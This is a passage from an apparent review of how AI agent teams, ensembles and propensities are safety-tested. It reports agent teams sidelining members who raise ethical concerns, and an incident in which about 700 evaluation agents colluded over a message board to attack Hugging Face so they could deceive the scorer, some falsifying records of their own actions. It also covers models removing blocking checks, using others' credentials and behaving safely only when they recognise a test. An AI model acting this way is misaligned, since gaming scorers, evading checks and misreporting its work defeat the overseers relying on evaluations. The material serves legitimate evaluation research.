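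The main safety score should therefore come from the complete system, with the same members, combining rule and settings as in deployment. This takes more runs than testing one model: an ensemble of five needs 1,495 model runs to produce the 299 decisions without a failure that bound the failure rate at 1%. If the developer replaces a member, the score no longer applies, because even a more accurate member may fail on the same cases as the others more often than the old one did.

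Evaluators should still keep each member's answer and trace from these tests. If most of the ensemble's failures are unanimous, adding another similar model will probably not help, and the developer should look for better information or a different kind of check. If most failures come from narrow votes, a stricter voting threshold may prevent them. Evaluators can also use the records to check whether the ensemble is safer than its best member alone, which would be cheaper to run and easier to explain.

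## Teams of agents and the conduct of the whole

An evaluator can give every member of a voting ensemble the same question and work out how the ensemble would vote. But the members of a team of agents answer different questions, many of which they write for one another. In the discursive dilemma, an ensemble's answer can conflict with its members' reasons even though each member considered the whole question, whereas a team may have no member who considers the question on which safety depends.

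### Why the members' failure rates are not enough

Suppose the shop divides the work of refunds among three agents. The first reads the account and reports whether the order qualifies, the second writes to the customer, and the third pays the amount that the first reports. The shop's policy requires an identity check, but none of the agents' instructions mention it. Each agent could have a failure probability of zero on its own job while the team skips the check in every run. A single agent given the whole policy could have noticed that the check was missing.

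Messages between agents cause a different problem, because a failure probability applies to a particular prompt, and in a team most of an agent's prompts come from other agents. If the first agent writes "customer verified" just because the customer said so, the third agent receives a prompt that no tester may have thought of. Testers have to run the whole team to find out how often it produces such messages.

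The same agents can form a team that is much safer or much more dangerous than any one of them, depending on what the team does when a member refuses. Suppose each of five agents independently refuses a harmful request 30% of the time, so that one agent alone would go ahead 70% of the time. If a single refusal stops the work, the team goes ahead only 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). If the others can carry on without the members who refuse, the team goes ahead 99.8% of the time ($1-0.3^5$).

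### A consultancy that drops its objectors

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, a client asked for a business proposal in a scenario based on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the real case, a lender had pursued them through discriminatory loans. In the teams, agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal.

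The other two tasks involved programming. A project manager divided the work among coders, who built either a news recommender or a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the news data, false stories had more views on average, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A judge model rated the proposals from 1 to 7 on eight ethical criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. "Less aligned" in the title therefore means further from the developer's standard. A second set of criteria covered business value. For the software, the researchers ran the finished programs on new data and counted the false articles they recommended or the sepsis cases they missed. They rescaled all the scores to between 0 and 1. The table shows how much a team's average score differed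 from a single agent's for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams got better business results and behaved worse on all three kinds of task. With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on two of them and stayed the same on the third.

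Refusals explain part of the consulting result, because a single agent that refuses gets a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. On the original scale, single agents running Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams did. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations. The gap also appears within scenarios, which matters because removing refusals could skew the comparison if single agents had refused mainly the worst scenarios. For a request to expand a social media business, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41.

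The judge model probably exaggerated the difference. Crowdworkers rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a team had written them. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the judge. The gap was 0.87 standard deviations in the human ratings and 1.74 in the judge's. The crowdworkers were not specialists in ethics or law.

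The transcripts suggest how the gap arises. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering whether the proposal was ethical. When agents raised concerns, the others ignored their emails and then left them out of later ones, much as in the second team of the refusal example. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone. One coder approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation, although the coder had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

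Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with different structures, roles and connections. They found that the gap didn't depend strongly on the structure, but it did depend on the model. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5 mini often failed to send or format their emails properly, so single agents frequently got better business results. The paper's title originally said that AI organizations "are" less aligned, but it now says "can be", which fits these results better.

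### When safety is nobody's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. All four had worked on the earlier study, and they reused its software data, so this is a follow-up, not an independent replication. They ran each of five Claude models about 30 times in each arrangement. In the basic team, a project manager split the job among eight coders who couldn't message one another.

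The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were true. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer can't predict a model's gap on one task from its gap on another, or assume that more capable models will form safer teams. The design of the team seems to matter too, because Opus 4.1 had a sepsis gap of about 15 points in the earlier study.

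Srinivasan and colleagues propose *diffusion of responsibility* as the explanation. Psychologists have used this term since the 1960s for people's tendency to help less in an emergency when others are present. To measure it in the sepsis task, the researchers had a judge model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, seen that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to take each of these steps, even though any of a team's nine members could have done so.

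Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. When the researchers used a regression to compare runs with the same record of testing, discovery and repair, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, and even that could be due to chance.

The 84% does not prove causation, because the researchers controlled which arrangement each run used but not whether its agents tested the program. Something else may have led both to more testing and to better results. The judge model also had each run's final score when it labelled the transcript, though it had to support every label with a quotation. Diffusion of responsibility is a plausible main cause in the sepsis task, but most of the gap in the news task needs another explanation.

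The researchers tried having coders review one another's work, adding a dedicated reviewer for each coder, and sending everything to the manager for approval. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The next table gives the average change in the safety score, in percentage points, for some other arrangements compared with the basic team.

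| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all members | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety requirements from the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder in charge of safety | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Written requirements and a coder in charge | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Combining written requirements with a safety lead worked best. In the sepsis task, the benefit persisted in the worst tenth of runs. In the news task, the Opus 4.6 team still scored about 8 points below the single agent. The two parts seem to work differently: the lead made the team more likely to test the whole program and repair it, while the written requirements didn't increase testing and probably just made the coders' choices more cautious.

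The researchers also told all eight coders that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, whoever had caused it. This is nearly the same mandate as the safety lead's, but it didn't reliably close the gap, so giving everyone permission to fix things is apparently not enough. In the consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of the single agent.

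### Separating the team from everything else

To show that the team itself causes a difference, an evaluator has to hold constant the model, task, tools and total computation. The instructions should match as closely as the division of work allows. Shen and colleagues asked the single consultant to simulate a discussion among the same list of roles, so that role-play alone couldn't explain the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues included a single agent with an extra reminder about safety, because some of their remedies might have worked merely by mentioning safety.

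The main comparison in *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lacks such a match. Six models received harmful requests, first directly and then through a principal agent that could delegate the work to a subordinate. Harmful compliance rose with delegation for most of the models but fell for others, apparently because those models' principals often refused and rarely passed on harmful instructions. The principal, unlike the single agent, was also under pressure to complete the task, so the comparison mixes the effect of delegation with the effect of pressure. Removing the pressure eliminated about two thirds of the increase for one model and had almost no effect on another.

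These studies would be more informative with a third arrangement, in which the evaluator gives the agents the same separate jobs but blocks all messages between them beyond the handover of finished work. Suppose a single agent fails in 5% of runs, the divided agents without messages in 12%, and the full team in 20%. Dividing the work then adds 7 percentage points to the failure rate, and the messages add 8. The developer should address the first increase by letting somebody see the whole task, and the second by looking at what the agents tell one another.

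### The size of the group

A developer might test a team of five agents and deploy a team of fifty. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of size with a simple game. In each round, two agents from a group each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a memory of only its last five encounters and no information about the rest of the group, but nearly all groups eventually settle on one word.

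The groups' choices often differed from the agents' first preferences. With 24 agents, some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had, some developed a strong preference although their members had started out neutral, and some settled on the word their members had initially favored less. With Llama 3.1 and the pair "straight" and "gay", a single agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

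The explanation is that the agents' choices depend on what they remember. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, there are 1,365 possible memories, and the model has a probability of choosing the first word for each of them. A test of a single agent with an empty memory measures only one of those probabilities. The other 1,364 determine how the agents respond to one another. For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe the result with an equation for how the share of agents with each memory changes over time. With $s_m$ for the share that have memory $m$, it is

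$$\frac{ds_m}{dt}=\sum_{a,b}s_a\,s_b\,R(a,b\to m)-s_m$$

The sum counts the agents that acquire memory $m$, where $R(a,b\to m)$ is the chance that an agent with memory $a$ ends up with memory $m$ after meeting one with memory $b$. The last term counts the agents that lose memory $m$ in a new encounter. A few chance matches at the start can decide the winner in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the equation predicts the same winner every time. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

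The researchers ran most of the game with stored probabilities from the models, which they checked against live runs. The game shows that a safety score can depend on the number of agents even if nothing else changes, so an evaluator should test a team at the size it will have in use. Because this was a word game with older models, it doesn't show that a team of refund agents will behave differently once it reaches some size.

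### A team that nobody designed

In July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

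Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal answers. Their evidence came from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning traces. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could follow an idea or an assignment through the group.

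Stolen solutions would have been of little use to the agents, because they had already worked out how to produce the expected answers and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They also thought that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by a forbidden route, though OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. In the days before the attack, the group worked mostly on ways around this imagined check, and the attack grew out of that work.

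The investigators' conclusion describes what most of the joint work was for, but individual agents may have had other reasons for taking part. Agents that joined often recognised in their traces that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One of the leading coordinators also hoped the attack would let it replace its impossible task with an easier one.

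METR is cautious about this conclusion, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in the scorer. Missing records are probably not the main weakness. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and estimated from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, the records covered a little over 90% of it.

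Most transcripts were too long for people to study in full, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR can't rule out that the agents reading the transcripts lied. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, although all the cases found were small trials. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact non-public information.

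The conclusion about the main motive still seems fairly secure, because the topics of the messages, the order of events and the traces all support it. The evidence on how many agents had a particular motive is much weaker. It is also uncertain how much the communication added. The investigators think even long-running single agents probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results, but they had no comparison with the same agents on the same tasks without a message board.

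### Agents, messages, runs and harms

The incident produces very different figures depending on what the evaluator counts.

| What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents on the board that joined the attack | About 700 of 1,200 (58%) |
| Agents already active on the board that joined | Over 90% of 533 |
| All agents in the evaluation that joined | About 700 of tens of thousands |
| Messages and files about the attack at its height | Roughly 60% |
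| Attacks on Hugging Face | 1 |

The first two rows show how readily agents joined once they were in contact with the group. They can't be used to estimate the probability that another evaluation would lead to such an attack, because the agents influenced one another. If the correlation between their decisions was 0.9, the 533 agents provided about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Messages are even less suitable as a unit, since one agent can send hundreds, but they are useful for finding out who proposed an action and who objected.

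When estimating a failure probability, evaluators should treat one complete run of the whole team as a single trial. Each run should start from a clean environment, because messages left over from an earlier run would make the results depend on each other, as with the runs that AISI investigated. The judge should look for harm anywhere in the run, including harm to outsiders, and record its severity separately. Counting the agents that caused harm can't replace counting the harms, since one agent may cause several harms, or several agents may cause one together.

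Testing whole teams takes even more computation than testing ensembles. Bounding a failure rate at 1% requires 299 clean runs, which means 2,691 agent runs for a team of nine and 358,800 for a group of 1,200. Ten clean runs of the larger group would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

### Goals that no team could meet

Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately designed their software tasks so that safety conflicted with business goals. The sepsis program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 of them had sepsis. Even a perfect program could have caught only half the cases within the budget. The news recommender had to attract 5 million views and keep false articles to at most 5% of its list. No selection of 50 articles, the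 full list length, could attract that many views, and only 45 true articles were available, so at least 10% of any full list was false.

This limits what we can conclude from the gaps. A team with a low safety score may have written a competent program that prioritizes the budget. The researchers treat the single agent's compromise as the right one, which is easy to accept when a missed case is fatal but less obvious for a news site. Because every run contains a conflict, the experiments also can't show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work. If 2% of a team's jobs contained such a conflict, and the gap was 59 points on those jobs and zero on the rest, the team's overall safety score would be only 1.2 points lower.

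But impossible goals also occur by accident. The creators of the test OpenAI's agents took estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be beaten in the permitted way, and these tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Diffusion of responsibility might also occur without a conflict, because a team in which nobody runs the complete program could just as easily overlook an ordinary bug. Repeating the experiments with goals that a careful team can meet would show whether the gap remains.

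## Consistent failures and scattered failures

Suppose the shop owes a customer $10 and tests two refund agents thirty times each on that customer's message. The first pays $12 in every run. The second pays $8 in half its runs and $12 in the rest. Both agents are off by $2 every time, but the first agent's error is consistent and the second's is scattered. The shop can see this without reading any reasoning traces.

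Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this kind of difference to ask how very capable systems are likely to fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal nobody meant it to have, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a squared error into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(y-t)^2\right]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(\bar y-t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\bar y)^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

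Here $y$ is the outcome of one run, $t$ is the right outcome and $\bar y$ is the average outcome over all runs. Both refund agents have an error of 4. The first agent's average payment is $12, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0. The second agent's average is $10, so its squared bias is 0 and its variance is 4.

*Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error, so it is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Statisticians usually apply the decomposition to a model they retrain many times, but here the model stays fixed and the variance comes from running it repeatedly.

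### What the runs showed

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and a set of safety questions, such as how the model would react to a shutdown.

Their clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Questions that draw long reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question on GPQA and SWE-bench. The longer half of the runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting developers provide, slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

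In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the remaining errors became more scattered with size because bias fell faster than variance, but this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained models with at most 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the models grew, bias again fell faster than variance, which the researchers take as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But these models used greedy decoding from 4,096 starting points, so the variance presumably reflects differences between starting points, not between repeated runs.

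Ensembling reduced the scatter. On GPQA, the researchers averaged the probabilities that o4-mini gave to each answer over up to 32 runs. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. If the squared bias and the variance are both 0.1, for example, error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging ten runs cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 9%. The total error nearly halves, but almost all the remaining error is consistent. The researchers note that an agent that acts in the world often can't use this remedy because it can't undo its first attempt.

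### From scattered errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post on the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The inference applies only to goals that nobody trained the system to have. The researchers worry that bias from a faulty training objective, such as one that rewards a coding agent for fooling the tests, will come to dominate as models improve. They therefore want relatively more research on faulty objectives.

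The idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein's *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). For that post, five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The opinions of eleven people are weak evidence about future AI systems, so the case rests mainly on the newer experiments.

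### A deliberate act in 1% of runs

Rare failures cause a problem for the inference. Let the outcome be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let the failure probability be $p$. The right outcome is 0 and the average outcome is $p$, so the squared bias is $p^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the error is their sum, $p$. Therefore

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{p(1-p)}{p}=1-p$$

This follows from the definitions, but the paper does not report it. By this formula, an agent that deliberately steals customer data in 1% of its runs has an error-incoherence of 99%, and so does an agent that accidentally leaks the data in 1% of its runs.

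For a test with many prompts, the formula becomes $(1-\mu)(1-\rho)$, where $\mu$ is the mean failure rate and $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation between runs of the same prompt. Model A, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, scores 99%, while Model B, which always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, scores 0%. This difference is not evidence about whether either model had a purpose.

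The score also depends on what the evaluator counts as the same prompt. Suppose the log shows that monitoring is off in 1% of an agent's runs, and the agent steals data only in those runs, every time. If the evaluator pools all the runs, error-incoherence is 99%. If the evaluator treats the two kinds of log as two prompts, error-incoherence is zero, because the agent always fails on one and never on the other. Hägele and colleagues pooled some variation of this kind, because they showed the models ten different sets of example questions before each GPQA and MMLU question.

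How far the derivation carries over depends on the measure:

- On SWE-bench, it applies directly to each unit test, because the researchers used squared error on pass-or-fail results.
- On multiple-choice questions with squared error, it is exact if the model has only one wrong option to choose. With three wrong options, scattering the errors evenly among them raises error-incoherence to $1-\tfrac{2}{3}p$.
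- The paper's main measure for multiple-choice questions uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the logarithms of probabilities. If a model picks between two options, this measure makes rare failures look even more incoherent, as the table shows.
- In the main GPQA results for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, the models stated a probability for each option instead of picking one. The formula doesn't apply there, because a model that states the same wrong probabilities every time has no variance at all.
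- For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured only how much the answers differed from one another. These questions have no single right answer to measure bias against, so they have no error-incoherence.

| Failure probability | Error-incoherence with squared error | Error-incoherence with the logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
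| 90% | 10% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column uses the paper's method for avoiding the logarithm of zero, which adds one part in a trillion to every probability.

The formula doesn't by itself explain the finding about length. On SWE-bench, tasks that took more actions also had higher error rates, which alone should lower error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose anyway, so the failures must have spread more evenly over the unit tests. The formula does undermine the inference from scattered failures to the absence of a goal, especially for the rare, severe failures that matter most in safety.

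### Objections and replies

Soon after the paper appeared, RobertM (2026) objected in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the paper switches between a technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent by the technical definition, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue harmful goals. RobertM also considered the results on model size selective. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of the five groups of questions.

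A co-author of the paper replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship with model size as "inconsistent". Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post but defended the paper. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do little to influence how it divides into bias and variance, so measuring the trend is more informative than thought experiments.

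The sharpest disagreement concerns *deceptive schemers*, systems that hide a harmful goal until they can act on it. RobertM complained that the paper assumes such systems away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that they fit the bias category because they consistently bring about outcomes their developers don't want. Under the formula above, this is true only if a schemer acts in most runs or the evaluator separates the conditions in which it acts. A schemer that waits for a rare opportunity would count as incoherent if the test pools all conditions, and would produce no error to decompose if the test never offers that opportunity.

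In the comments, David Johnston offered a more modest defence, arguing that a system with strong general abilities and a wrong goal would usually know the best way to reach that goal, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore evidence against a system being of this kind, but Johnston called the experiments extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, with equal chances for each move, and a saboteur who expects inspections has a similar reason to be unpredictable.

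A model can make the same mistake every time. This counts against a third commenter's argument that the finding about length is trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined false answers that language models had given with high confidence and sampled each question ten more times. In alignment-trained models, 68.4% of these errors came back every time with the same invented name or other entity. This shows that a model can be consistently wrong without pursuing a goal, though the share would probably be lower among all errors, since the study selected the confident ones.

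*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a better objection to comparing long and short runs. A short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can support more. The question itself would then make longer runs scatter more, whatever model answered it. An evaluator could still use length to predict scattered errors, but couldn't conclude that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

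### Purposeful but irregular

Agents can also pursue a goal in only some runs. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) puts models in situations where protecting their assigned goal can mean doing harm. In one simulated setting, it reports a harmful-action rate of 45.3% over 94 such conflicts. By the formula, error-incoherence could be as high as 55% there, though it would be lower if the harm was concentrated in some of the conflicts.

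*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes failures that are more like industrial accidents, in which helpful agents run into errors in their environment, start exploring without guidance and end up taking unsafe actions. But it also cites anecdotes of agents that consistently attacked a database after reading its detailed error messages, so failures that begin by accident can still be consistent. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the agents' reasoning traces, not the pattern of outcomes, to separate intended harm from mistakes.

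### Tendencies with an ideal band

RobertM also objected that the tiny models' bias came from a lack of ability, which is different from a tendency to do the wrong thing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) developed a way to measure such tendencies, which it calls *propensities*. The method starts from the models used in educational testing, where more ability always helps, but allows for failures caused by either too much or too little of a propensity.

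Each task therefore has an ideal band, from a lower limit $b_l$ to an upper limit $b_u$. If $\theta$ is the strength of the system's tendency, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b_l)\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(a(b_u-\theta)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The number $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and $A$ makes the chance of success 100% in the middle. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the ordinary model of ability.

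Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that prefers red to blue and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the system fail. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a strong preference would make it fail. The second task has a wider band, so the same system can fail the first and pass the second.

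In the shop, the tendency might be caution. An agent with too little caution pays fraudulent claims, and one with too much denies genuine ones. For a band from −1 to 1 and an $a$ of 2.7, an agent with a caution of 0 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds 57% of the time and one at 2 succeeds 7% of the time. Scattered failures can therefore come from a fixed trait. The caution of the agent at 1 never changes, but the agent fails in 43% of runs on such a task, which gives an error-incoherence of 57%.

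The researchers estimated $\theta$ by choosing the value that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. They tested four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 followed written guidelines to assign each question a band on a scale from −3 to 3. The questions were easy so that failures would reflect the propensity rather than a lack of ability.

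According to the paper, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining them with measures of ability worked better than using either alone. The gain wasn't universal. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that adding propensities made a difference for ultracrepidarianism on benchmarks such as TimeQA and MentalQA, where the text doesn't answer half of the questions and a habit of answering anyway should matter most. The researchers used prompts to push the models towards different levels of each tendency, so the results show less about differences that arise without such instructions.

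The follow-up extends the method to 28 propensities, including some closer to safety, such as the need for power and Machiavellianism. It doesn't measure any system yet, but it shows that the bands are hard to place. One language model wrote 8,376 questions with intended bands, and another estimated the bands from the finished questions. The second model matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. A misplaced band can distort the estimate of $\theta$.

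Such a trait explains behaviour roughly as brittleness explains why a glass broke. It accounts for failure on one task and success on another, and it implies what would change the result. If the shop lowered the agent's caution from 2 to 0, the agent should stop denying genuine refunds on tasks with the band above. The trait is more than a new name for the denials only if it also predicts cases the shop didn't use to estimate it, which is why the held-out tasks matter. But $\theta$ comes entirely from outcomes, so it is still an aggregate outcome measure. It can show that an agent is too cautious without showing what the agent took into account when it denied a particular refund.

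## What outcomes alone cannot tell apart

The shop's owner may not care what its refund agent takes into account, as long as the agent stops denying genuine refunds. This attitude is reasonable in much safety work, so anyone who wants evaluators to study a system's reasons as well as its results has to explain what the results leave out.

### The case for judging by results

Harm comes from what a system does. A customer wrongly denied $40 loses that money whatever led to the denial, and a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent protects people even if the model refused for a silly reason. Outcomes are also easier to check than reasons. Two people can look at the shop's payment records and agree on whether the agent paid, but they have to infer its rationale, and an ensemble may not have a single rationale.

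Medicine often accepts treatments on results alone. In a British trial published in 1948, 4 of 55 tuberculosis patients who received streptomycin died within six months, compared with 14 of 52 who received only bed rest. Doctors used the drug for years before biologists worked out how it acts on the bacterium.

AI developers also rely heavily on observed behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. A developer should fix each of these problems whatever the model's reasons were.

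However, streptomycin acts on the bacterium in the same way in a trial and on an ordinary ward. If it worked only while researchers were watching, the trial would be poor evidence of how it works elsewhere. Medical researchers already guard against a related problem. Patients who know they are receiving the drug may feel better for that reason alone, so researchers often hide who receives it. A language model's behaviour can depend on any part of the text of a test, including signs that it is a test.

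### Two policies with the same record

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what test results can establish about a system whose behaviour depends on such signs. A *policy* here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The argument has three premises:

- A test is finite, so the evaluator sees the system in only some of the situations it could meet.
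- The set of possible policies is rich enough to include some that respond to signs of a test, such as a standard opening message.
- At least two of these policies behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. For example, one may be safe everywhere and the other only when the signs are present.

If the evaluator has only the test results $D$, these two policies give them exactly the same probability:

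$$\frac{P(D\mid\text{safe everywhere})}{P(D\mid\text{safe only in tests})}=1$$

This is Kaur's likelihood ratio again, and a value of 1 means that the results shouldn't shift belief between these two policies at all. No analysis of the results can tell the policies apart. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*.

Running the same prompts more times doesn't remove any of the premises. New prompts widen the test, but if they carry the same signs, the second policy will be safe on them too. Suppose a regulator starts with the beliefs in the first column below and then sees only clean results from such a test.

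| Hypothesis | Before the test | After 520 clean runs | After 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe everywhere | 90% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Fails in 1% of runs everywhere | 9% | 0.05% | practically 0% |
| Safe only in recognisable tests | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The test is very good at ruling out the model that fails openly. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find concrete failures and set limits on behaviour within the tested conditions. But the third hypothesis becomes slightly more probable, because the test provides no evidence against it and eliminates one of its rivals.

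The third premise comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a policy that is safe only in tests. A regulator with good reason to put that probability at one in a million could accept a test that never lowers it.

Such a policy also doesn't require any intention to deceive, since an agent may have learned to rely on a feature that every test happens to contain. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this fragility from strategic behaviour but notes that the two look the same during the test.

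In a small simulation, agents have to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. A tester would almost certainly have seen the difference after removing the guardrails from twenty layouts, but not after running a million more episodes with guardrails.

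Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to print "REFUSE" after a standard opening message announcing an evaluation and "COMPLY" after another announcing deployment. With those exact messages, the model printed the intended label every time on new prompts. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy, but not that it tends to do so by accident, since Santos-Grueiro trained the switch on purpose.

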